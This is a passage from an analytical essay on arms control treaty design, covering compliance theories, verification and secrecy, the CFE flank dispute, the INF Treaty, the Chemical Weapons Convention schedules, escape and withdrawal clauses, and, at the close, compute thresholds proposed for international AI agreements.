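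If these are the causes, sanctions are mostly the wrong remedy, and the parties should clarify the rules, help those struggling to comply and talk to each other. Chayes and Chayes add that when breaches are widespread, the original bargain probably didn't reflect the interests of those living under it, which would mean the negotiators put the line in the wrong place.

Good compliance can also mean that a line is in the wrong place. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

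Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that a high rate of compliance may show only that treaties require little. They imagine a school official who finds that wrong notes at concerts have not increased after a 75% cut in rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that the orchestras switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years on one that they expect everyone to break.

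They use "depth" to mean how much a treaty asks of its members, which is nearly the same as strictness. They illustrate the link between depth and enforcement with two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs without an agreement. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5% holds if a cheat can expect two periods of retaliation, but no cut above about 37% holds, even if the retaliation lasts for ever. The exact figures depend on the functions they chose, but the pattern is what we would expect from the compliance condition.

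Several arms control treaties required little of their parties. The SALT I interim agreement froze American land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and SALT II allowed each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. In trade, penalties have become stronger as tariff cuts have deepened over the decades. Before the World Trade Organization, a country accused of a violation could veto the ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. The WTO made authorisation close to automatic.

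Downs and colleagues take their evidence of deliberate breaches from trade and fishing as well as arms control. Hardly anyone claimed that the European Community had misunderstood the trade rules when it subsidised wheat flour and pasta. They blame such breaches mainly on pressure from domestic interest groups. Their example from arms control, the Washington Naval Treaty, is less clear-cut. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20% over their announced size, which is hard to blame on ambiguity or a lack of capacity. They also cite the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were about 3,000 tons over their limit of 33,000. The US Navy justified the excess with a clause that allowed extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack, so these two ships fit Chayes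 and Chayes's account better.

An agreement on oil tankers shows most clearly how enforcement can secure compliance. From 1954 to 1978, a treaty limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were at least three times the legal limit and sometimes thirty times. A new agreement then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks took up cargo space and cost owners money, yet nearly all owners complied. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship without them, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The new agreement placed a greater burden on owners, but it increased the chance of detection and the penalty by much more.

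The INF Treaty, the START treaty and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe appear to be counterexamples to the theory of Downs and colleagues, because all three required large cuts without providing for penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may have been close to what Moscow would have made anyway. This may be true, but it makes their theory hard to refute, since anyone can reclassify a strict treaty as a shallow one once states have complied with it. A fair test would need an advance estimate of what each state would do without the treaty.

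The two accounts are more useful when applied to different decisions than when treated as rivals. Advice and technical help suit a party that wants to comply but can't. They offer little to negotiators considering a lower cap, because compliance with the old cap doesn't show how parties would behave under the new one.

### Why the strictest treaties may have few members

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett modelled how countries decide whether to join a treaty that no outside authority can enforce. In his model, a member stays only if leaving would make it worse off. He found that such a treaty attracts many members only when it achieves little more than they would have achieved without it.

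Suppose that each of 100 countries can pay 5 to cut its pollution, and that each cut is worth 2 to every country, including the one that makes it. Three countries can form a stable treaty, because each pays 5 and gets 6. If one left, the other two would stop cutting, because each would be paying 5 to get 4, and the leaver would lose its net gain of 1. A fourth country would gain 3 (8 − 5) by joining, but it gains 6 by staying out while the other three keep cutting. The treaty therefore stays at three members, although every country would gain 195 (200 − 5) if all 100 joined.

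Downs and colleagues quote Barrett's doubt that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, achieved much more than countries would have done on their own. Barrett later gave the treaty more credit in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), stressing that members restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members, which made it costly to stay out. A treaty can therefore need one penalty for breaking its rules and another for refusing to join.

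A treaty between two rivals mostly avoids this problem, because if one withdraws, the other is no longer bound either. But the problem returns when a country outside the treaty builds what the two have given up.

### What inspectors see besides the treaty item

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states so seldom limit their weapons mainly because monitoring risks showing a rival where to strike. In the joining condition, this risk falls under monitoring, which is one of several drawbacks.

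Their model has a state B that may build a weapon in secret and a state A that watches it. In each period B can pay a cost k to try, and it succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. A deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating. W is what B could get once armed, V is what it gets if the deal has broken down, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts the next period. The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating. S is the surplus both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and B loses its share if A detects the attempt or if B succeeds and reveals its new weapon. This is the compliance condition again, with the lost benefits of the deal as the penalty.

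The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement. Above it, A learns so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the deal, so B won't accept that much transparency. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection system will satisfy both states. The strict line in the earlier example needs a detection chance of more than 50%. If B can safely allow only 40%, the negotiators can only bargain over the line itself.

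Without the security requirement, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because B can open up enough that A is certain to notice any attempt. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

A stricter limit can increase the minimum monitoring a treaty needs. Coe and Vaynman compare limiting a technically advanced country to a hundred nuclear weapons with limiting it to zero. The zero limit needs closer monitoring because one hidden bomb adds little to an arsenal of a hundred but transforms the position of a country that is supposed to have none. They also describe a stricter rule that would have been easier to check. If the great powers of the 1920s had banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, nobody would have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the ban would have badly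 damaged those countries' economies.

The first of the three periods used to test the model is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when the country was allowed no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in inspection teams. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. The United States took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

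Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces, because they could check limits on warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. But the powers could not tell an airliner factory from a bomber factory without going inside. Britain refused such inspections because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and American officials worried about what Japan would learn about US defences in the Philippines.

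Downs and colleagues cite a historian who found that the United States missed most of Japan's naval violations. That seems to contradict this account, but both can be true, because the British Admiralty expected to miss small excesses in tonnage and thought them tolerable as long as it could see any large ones.

American and Soviet officials weighed the same problem from the start of the Cold War. A 1951 CIA study noted that more thorough inspections would expose more Soviet concealment but also more American secrets. Most of the agreements that followed covered things satellites could count.

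Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but they don't show how often secrecy has blocked a deal, because Coe and Vaynman did not choose them at random. Officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can also say they are protecting secrets. For example, the article reports that Soviet leaders concluded in the 1980s that their generals opposed inspections largely to conceal waste and incompetence.

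The claim that full inspections would have prevented the Iraq war is also too strong. American law had supported the removal of Saddam's government since 1998, and proof that he had no weapons would not have changed that. The basic model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of them would make little difference but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, and the dispute over Soviet test yields suggests that the rate can be high.

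*The Purposes of Arms Control* offers a rival explanation, arguing that states often use treaties to gain an advantage, as the United States and Britain did when they limited Japan to six tons of battleships for every ten allowed to each of them. Inspections cannot resolve a dispute over which state should be stronger. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply, through a treaty. That is true of the stronger state, but the treaty also needs the weaker state's consent.

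### Russia and the flank limits

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, capped the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery and aircraft that NATO and the Soviet bloc could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. It also set lower caps for the northern and southern flanks of this area, to stop Moscow from redeploying forces from central Europe to the borders of Norway or Turkey. After the Soviet Union broke up, the flank caps applied to two Russian military districts, one around St Petersburg and one in the North Caucasus. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, Russia could keep no more than 700 tanks, 580 armoured vehicles and 1,280 artillery pieces in active units there, plus others in storage.

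Russia and Ukraine asked for relief from the flank limits in the autumn of 1992, according to the US government's information service, USINFO. Ukraine objected to the cost of moving units and building new bases in the interior. Russia wanted more armoured vehicles near the unstable Caucasus. The other parties did not change the limits.

In December 1994 Russia sent its army into Chechnya, in the North Caucasus, and within a month it had more than 40,000 troops and police there. By the spring of 1995 its equipment far exceeded the southern limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In May President Clinton insisted that Russia comply by the November deadline and wait until a conference the following spring to request any changes. *Allies Alter Treaty to Save It*, published in the Los Angeles Times in September, reported that NATO governments began to reconsider once it was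 clear that Russia would not comply. In November Russia met its overall limits but not its flank limits.

In May 1996 the parties agreed to a revision that kept the numerical limits but removed several Russian regions and one Ukrainian region from the flank zone. The table shows what this meant for Russian equipment in the original, larger zone. The last two columns use figures from Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE*, and the first includes equipment in storage.

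| Equipment | Original limit | Russian holdings in 1996 | Limit from 31 May 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,300 | 1,897 | 1,800 |
| Armoured vehicles | 1,380 | 4,397 | 3,700 |
| Artillery | 1,680 | 2,422 | 2,400 |

Russia therefore had to give up very little of what it had deployed in breach of the treaty, except some armoured vehicles. Western defence officials complained to the Los Angeles Times that Moscow had strong-armed the other parties. Jamestown Foundation's *Is the CFE Agreement Unraveling?* similarly criticises the redrawn map, arguing that it validated Russia's wish to station more forces near its neighbours.

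Defenders of the revision pointed out that Russia had a real security problem. They could also point out that, under the treaty, members had destroyed about 50,000 heavy weapons by the end of 1995 and inspectors were visiting bases across Europe. The American government put preserving the treaty first. It would have been odd to abandon it over the limits on two districts, in one of which Russia was fighting a war on its own territory.

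The history partly supports both views. Russia had asked for a change two years before the war, so it did not invent the complaint to excuse the breach. But the other parties granted in 1996 what they had refused in 1992, and the main change in between was that Russia had broken the limit. Loosening the limit was probably right, but by waiting until Russia had broken it, the other parties taught Moscow that a breach worked better than a request.

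In 1995 a Russian general also announced that his country could not afford to finish destroying weapons that the Soviet Union had moved east of the Urals, and asked for an extension to 1998, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That looks like the lack of capacity that Chayes and Chayes describe. Lack of capacity does not seem to explain the excess weapons in the Caucasus, because Russia had spent money to put them there.

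The revised treaty worked for another decade. In 1999 the parties signed an updated version, which NATO members refused to ratify until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007. It demanded, among other things, an end to the flank limits on its territory, so the revision had not satisfied it. NATO members kept giving Russia their data until November 2011, which CACI Analyst (2015) calls a serious mistake. Russia formally left in 2023, and NATO members suspended the treaty.

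There is little evidence that this collapse can be traced back to 1996. By 2007 Russia's main grievances were NATO's expansion and the unratified update to the treaty. A firmer response in 1996 might have either made Russia more careful or ended the treaty eleven years earlier.

### A total ban that lasted

The INF Treaty suggests that strict lines are not generally fragile. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of medium range outright. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years, and the treaty lasted more than three decades.

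Negotiators nearly failed to agree on how to verify the missile ban. The missiles were small and travelled on vehicles, so satellites could lose track of them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet visitors would see stealth technology and industrial secrets. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one missile factory. It also devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both governments accepted that some cheating could go undetected under this system.

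The total ban made inspection easier. If each side had been allowed a hundred mobile missiles, an inspector who found one in a forest would have had to work out whether it was the hundred-and-first. Under a ban, a single missile was a breach. This is compatible with the argument that zero needs closer monitoring than a hundred, because the two cases differ in what a cheat would gain. A few hidden missiles would have added little to arsenals of many thousands of nuclear weapons, whereas a first bomb gives a country a nuclear capability it never had. A limit of zero therefore makes any breach easier to recognise, but increases the value of a breach mainly where the permitted alternatives are poor.

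The INF Treaty was less strict than it looked because it left both countries good alternatives. They could still put missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to the new inspection plan and to a lower Soviet estimate of what inspectors could learn. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds of talks and wanted better relations for many reasons, so the case can't separate the effect of the inspection plan from the effect of his leadership.

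Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, as its text provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia eventually acknowledged the missile but said that it could fly only 480 km, just short of the 500 km where the ban began. American intelligence officials replied that Russia had flown it much further from a fixed launcher and had then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed tests from fixed launchers for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Under the ban, inspectors did not have to count missiles, but compliance still depended on a missile's measured range, which inspectors no longer had the right to check.

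The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that a breach need not end an agreement. The United States negotiated the INF Treaty while the Soviet Union was still building the illegal Krasnoyarsk radar. They also criticise the American withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory. Russia had broken some of that treaty's rules, but the flights still gave Washington useful information about Russian forces during the Ukraine crisis of 2014. By 2019 the INF Treaty provided no such information, and if Russia was violating it, as Washington charged, it restrained only the United States.

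The other American motive was China, which had never joined the treaty and whose missiles were mostly of the kind it banned. Russian leaders had made a similar complaint since the mid-2000s about the missiles of countries near Russia's borders.

### What strictness explains

The INF Treaty's limits and the flank limits hardly changed while they were in force, but they became harder to comply with as circumstances changed. A cap of 580 armoured vehicles in active units had little effect on Russia in peacetime but was unworkable once it was at war in the Caucasus. The INF Treaty's ban on medium-range missiles became a larger sacrifice for both parties as other countries built them. Negotiators can't control how much a party will want to exceed a limit ten years later, and a withdrawal clause lets that party leave legally.

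Strictness explains refusals best. Iran's rejection of zero enrichment is a clear example, and so is Britain's refusal of inspections between the wars, if we count monitoring as part of the burden a strict line imposes. Strictness explains breaches only together with detection and penalties, as the tanker owners showed when they obeyed the more expensive rule.

Strictness hardly explains some cases. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, but the deal's enrichment limits applied to Iran, and the US president objected that they were too loose. Iraq had no banned weapons in 2003, and a looser limit would not have helped it, because its problem was proving that it complied with the existing one.

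## Flexibility: permitted uses and ways to change the line

Negotiators can make a treaty easier to accept by allowing legitimate activity below the line. They can also agree in advance on how the parties may move the line, suspend it or withdraw from the treaty. People call both flexibility, but they are separate choices, since a treaty can ban an activity completely and still make the ban easy to revise.

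Allowing legitimate activity reduces what a state gives up by joining a treaty, and a way to change the line reduces the risk of being stuck with a bad bargain. But governments can abuse both, by hiding a weapons programme inside a permitted industry or by using a right to revise or leave as soon as the line starts to restrict them.

### A ban by purpose, with thresholds for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention has to prevent chemical warfare without closing the chemical industry, so its ban depends on purpose. Under the official text, OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals counts as a weapon, as do the ingredients for making it, unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose. The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include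 industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

This definition covers chlorine, which water companies use as a disinfectant and which is not on any of the convention's lists. International investigators concluded that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine from helicopters on the towns of Talmenes in 2014 and Sarmin in 2015, which was a breach regardless of the quantity used.

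A ban based only on purpose, like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, would give inspectors little idea of where to look. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, with thresholds that determine which plants a government must declare and which inspectors routinely visit. The quantities below are yearly amounts, mostly for a single plant or site.

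| Group | Examples | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g, or any amount made for protective purposes | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A | BZ, an incapacitating drug | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A | Amiton, a pesticide turned nerve agent | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
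| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

These thresholds are triggers, and a plant below them still has to obey the ban. A country may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and must make most of them at a single small facility, in vessels of at most 100 litres. A tonne of nerve agent could kill a great many civilians, but it is small beside the 72,304 tonnes that countries declared when they joined, all of which they had destroyed by July 2023, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think* (Costanzi, 2023).

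The thresholds rise from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3 mainly because commercial use rises. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use, so a threshold of 100 grams affects few laboratories. Industry may make Schedule 3 chemicals in huge quantities. For example, manufacturers now use millions of tonnes of phosgene to make plastics, although it killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas. If governments had to declare every kilogram, inspectors would spend nearly all their time on harmless factories.

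The inspections also become lighter. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 site and can stay for 96 hours. For a Schedule 3 site, they give 120 hours' notice and can stay for 24 hours. Each country also has a yearly limit on inspections of Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, set at three plus 5% of its declared sites, up to 20. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive eight inspections a year, about one for every twelve sites, while a country with 1,000 can receive only 20, or one for every fifty.

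This limits the burden on countries with large chemical industries, but it means a plant could make 150 tonnes of phosgene a year without ever receiving a routine inspection. To address this gap, the convention lets any party demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member country. No party requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

The exception for law enforcement has also caused trouble. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. The convention had no clear rule on whether police could use such drugs. In 2021 its members decided by vote, over Russian objections, that spraying them is not a legitimate form of law enforcement.

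### How the missing nerve agents got onto the list

Schedule 1 originally omitted the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in the 1970s and 1980s. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, had revealed the programme in 1992, the year before governments signed the treaty. Using the agents as weapons was already illegal, but a laboratory that made a few kilograms did not have to declare them, and the one-tonne cap did not apply.

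In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. Dawn Sturgess, who was not a target, later died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020, *Updating the CWC*).

The convention has two procedures for changing its text. An amendment to the main articles fails if any country votes against it, and every country that voted for it must ratify it before it takes effect. Changes to the chemical lists are much easier and need no ratification. The organisation's 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council supports a change and no country objects within another 90 days, the change takes effect for everyone 180 days after members receive notice. If a country objects, the proposal goes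 to the full conference, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if members can't reach consensus.

On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. The Council approved the proposal in January 2019, the first time it had agreed to expand the schedule (Sanders-Zakre, *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*, 2019). Russia had meanwhile submitted a list of its own. According to CBW Events (2019), Russia objected in April to the Council's decision on the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to the one on the Russian proposal. Russia then suggested changes to its list, and the United States and Britain welcomed them. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus that November, and Russia dropped its opposition once its own additions were included, according to the Associated Press report *Novichok, nerve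 agent used in Russian ex-spy poisoning* (2019).

The new entries, three families and one single chemical, took effect on 7 June 2020, nearly 20 months after the first proposal. The change would have taken about a year if nobody had objected. That is still quick for a treaty with 193 members, especially since the country under suspicion was one of them. The possibility of a vote probably helped, because Russia could delay the change but could not be sure of blocking it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, instead decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used this rule to block updates to the group's lists.

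In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with what appears to have been a type of Novichok that was still unlisted. Chemists can always make a variant that the drafters did not foresee, so the convention needs the ban by purpose as well as the lists.

The members have also used the easier procedure to loosen a rule. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison in Schedule 1, is useful in medical tests. Since 1999, laboratories have been able to send up to 5 milligrams of it abroad for these tests without giving the usual 30 days' notice.

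### Telling civilian from military use

The convention's light inspections fit the broader argument of Vaynman and Volpe, who classify technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. They expect agreement to be hardest when the two uses look alike and the technology is widely used, because states can't accept the inspections that would make a treaty credible.

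They tested the argument on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed so much over time that they count as two cases, for a total of 29.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, such as long-range rockets since 1970. Agreements face few obstacles | 16 cases, such as warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with no inspections or restricted ones |
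| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, such as nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, with a narrow ban, close inspections or both | 5 cases, such as drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970. Almost no agreements |

The history of rocket limits suggests that agreement is easier when military and civilian uses can be told apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements followed. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the clearer difference between missiles and space rockets, though spy satellites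 were also improving in those years.

In the 1960s American intelligence agencies were confident that they could recognise a bomb in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons there without providing for inspections in orbit. But by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban would disclose too much.

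Civilian and military nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. But they are isolated from most other military activity. When West German officials considered inspections in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage in their nuclear industry and did not mention wider military secrets. Chemical weapons also have few military roles, but the civilian chemical industry is widespread, so companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

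The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, knowing which negotiations had succeeded, and only two cases fall in the group where they expect agreement to be easiest. They expected no agreements in the group that includes biological weapons, yet they count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their argument because its lack of verification made it defective. Politics may also explain some of the failures, since the talks on anti-satellite weapons took place during some of the worst years of the later Cold War.

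Vaynman and Volpe's argument helps to show when a treaty can safely allow civilian activity. The parties can permit a lot of it if outsiders can tell weapons from civilian technology. Otherwise the parties have to accept inspections, as nuclear states do, or permit less. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be hard to distinguish from civilian AI, and expect AI to be widely used. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but acknowledge that others could then respond only after the harm is done.

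### Tightening a limit by vote

Parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits without ratifying each change. The treaty controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996.

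They did this through a procedure called adjustment. The parties first try to reach consensus on a new schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The new schedule binds every party about six months after official notice, including any that voted against it. The parties have always reached consensus, but a country that holds out knows the others could outvote it.

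Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in refrigerators but strongly warm the climate. The United States did not ratify this amendment until 2022. Governments that join accept that other parties may speed up the phase-out of chemicals they have already agreed to control, but they are protected from having controls on new chemicals imposed on them.

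Parties could adjust the limits as the science and the industry changed. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. Chemical companies found substitutes sooner and more cheaply than they had expected, so a schedule that looked demanding in 1987 was soon too loose. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to help cover the cost.

The protocol also exempts uses for which a substance is hard to replace, such as CFCs in asthma inhalers, and governments have sometimes applied this exemption broadly. Developed countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide, in 2005. That year the United States obtained exemptions, largely for strawberry and tomato growers, worth about 37% of its original consumption, which was more than the 30% it had been allowed the year before the ban.

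Arms control lacks some of the conditions behind the procedure. Every country benefits from a thicker ozone layer, and none becomes less safe because its neighbour uses more CFCs than it does. But a cut in missiles may hurt one rival more than the other, so governments are unlikely to let a majority of other states decide how many they can keep. Majority voting is also impossible in a treaty between two countries.

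The speed of the response to a breach also matters. Emissions of one banned CFC began to rise around 2012. Scientists reported the increase in 2018, traced much of it to eastern China, and found that emissions had fallen again by 2019. The ozone layer could survive a response that took about seven years, but a limit on enriched uranium would be useless if the response were that slow.

The procedure for updating the chemical weapons lists shows that states will accept binding changes by vote even in a weapons treaty. The procedure works partly because a country that complies has little at stake. A newly listed chemical was already illegal as a weapon, so listing it mainly brings declarations, inspections and trade restrictions, and does not change the balance of forces between rivals.

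### An escape clause with a price

An escape clause lets a party temporarily exceed a limit without leaving the agreement. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner developed the case for such clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, two governments have promised each other low tariffs, but neither can predict how much pressure domestic industries will put on it. An escape clause lets a government under unusual pressure raise its tariffs temporarily if it accepts a penalty, such as having to compensate its partner.

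An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the penalty for using an escape clause matters. Suppose a government would gain 4 from exceeding the limit in an ordinary year and 15 in a crisis, but would lose 12 from breaking the treaty because its partner would stop cooperating. Without an escape clause, it complies until the first crisis and then breaks the treaty. If it can use an escape clause with a penalty of 8, it complies in ordinary years, but in a crisis it accepts the penalty and returns to compliance afterwards. With a penalty of 3 it would use the clause every year, and with a penalty above 12 it would break the treaty in a crisis instead. The penalty therefore has to be between 4 and 12.

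Trade law has a similar provision, the safeguard clause, which the United States used in March 2002 to impose tariffs of up to 30% on steel. Judges at the World Trade Organization ruled that it had not met the clause's conditions, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American goods. The United States lifted the tariffs in December 2003, and both sides remained in the organisation.

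The argument is weaker for weapons because a temporary escape can have a permanent result. Tariffs can come down again, but a country that exceeds an enrichment limit for a year may have a bomb by the end, and no compensation would restore its rivals' earlier position. The reason for an escape is also harder to verify. Import figures are public, whereas a government that claims a threat to its security can keep the evidence secret. Requiring compensation doesn't protect the other parties if they can't enforce it, and Russia gave almost nothing in return for the looser flank limits it obtained in 1996.

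Negotiators can reduce these problems by tying any loosening of a limit to an event that all parties can observe. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. They agreed that the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy failed to accept that limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the Americans put 16-inch guns on their next battleships. In 1938 the three countries also raised the tonnage limit to 45,000 because they suspected that Japan was building larger ships. The treaty allowed both changes, which preserved the agreement but gave up much of its restraint, as we would expect when the main rival has not joined.

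### Leaving, and letting a treaty expire

Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can do so on 90 days' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council what those events are, but it does not need anyone's agreement that they justify withdrawal.

Easy exit weakens deterrence, because a heavy penalty for breach does little to deter a state that can leave lawfully, face a much smaller penalty, and then build the weapon. A notice period helps only if it is long enough for others to respond and the departing state has not already used its membership to prepare. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, suspended the decision one day before it took effect, and revived it in January 2003, claiming that only one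 day of notice remained. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

If states could not withdraw, however, they might refuse to join, or stay and cheat. Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on arms agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He suggests that cheating is less risky for governments without a free press or competing political parties. He also argues that a breach may point to a real problem, such as a shift in the military balance since the treaty was signed. His view that the parties should correct such problems before the disadvantaged side cheats or leaves supports revising limits early.

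Open withdrawal at least warns the other parties, but it can undermine other agreements and damage trust. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, although Russia was complying with it. The next day Russia abandoned START II, which had not entered into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Perkovich reports that many countries now doubt whether they can trust the United States in negotiations.

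An expiry date lets a hesitant government try a limit without accepting it for ever. Italy and West Germany, among others, opposed a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s because they did not know how it would affect their industries and security. The negotiators settled on 25 years, with reviews every five years and a conference at the end to decide the treaty's future. In 1995, after seeing how the treaty worked, the members extended it indefinitely. A review date without an expiry date gives governments less flexibility, since the limits continue even if the review achieves nothing.

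New START shows the danger of an expiry date. The treaty took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five years. In 2020 the Trump administration withheld an extension while it pressed for a broader deal that would include China. Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty for the full five years in February 2021, two days before it would have ended. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments had made no formal agreement when the treaty and its cap of 1,550 warheads expired on 5 February 2026.

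New START's expiry date was only one cause of the limit's end. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, and inspections had already stopped. A permanent treaty might have survived only on paper, but a government that wanted to exceed 1,550 warheads would have had to announce its withdrawal or be seen breaking the limit. Instead, the limit lapsed unless both governments acted to keep it. Inaction had the opposite effect under the Iran deal's snapback procedure, where the old sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

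## Compute thresholds in proposed AI agreements

No treaty yet sets a numerical limit on AI that governments could tighten, suspend or let expire, but researchers have drafted several such limits, mostly on training compute. The highest proposed cap is a thousand times the lowest. The lowest would ban training runs that cost about a million dollars, while the highest would probably have allowed every model released by mid-2025.

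### Why drafters count operations

A developer can count compute while training is under way, and can usually estimate it before starting. For a language model, the standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

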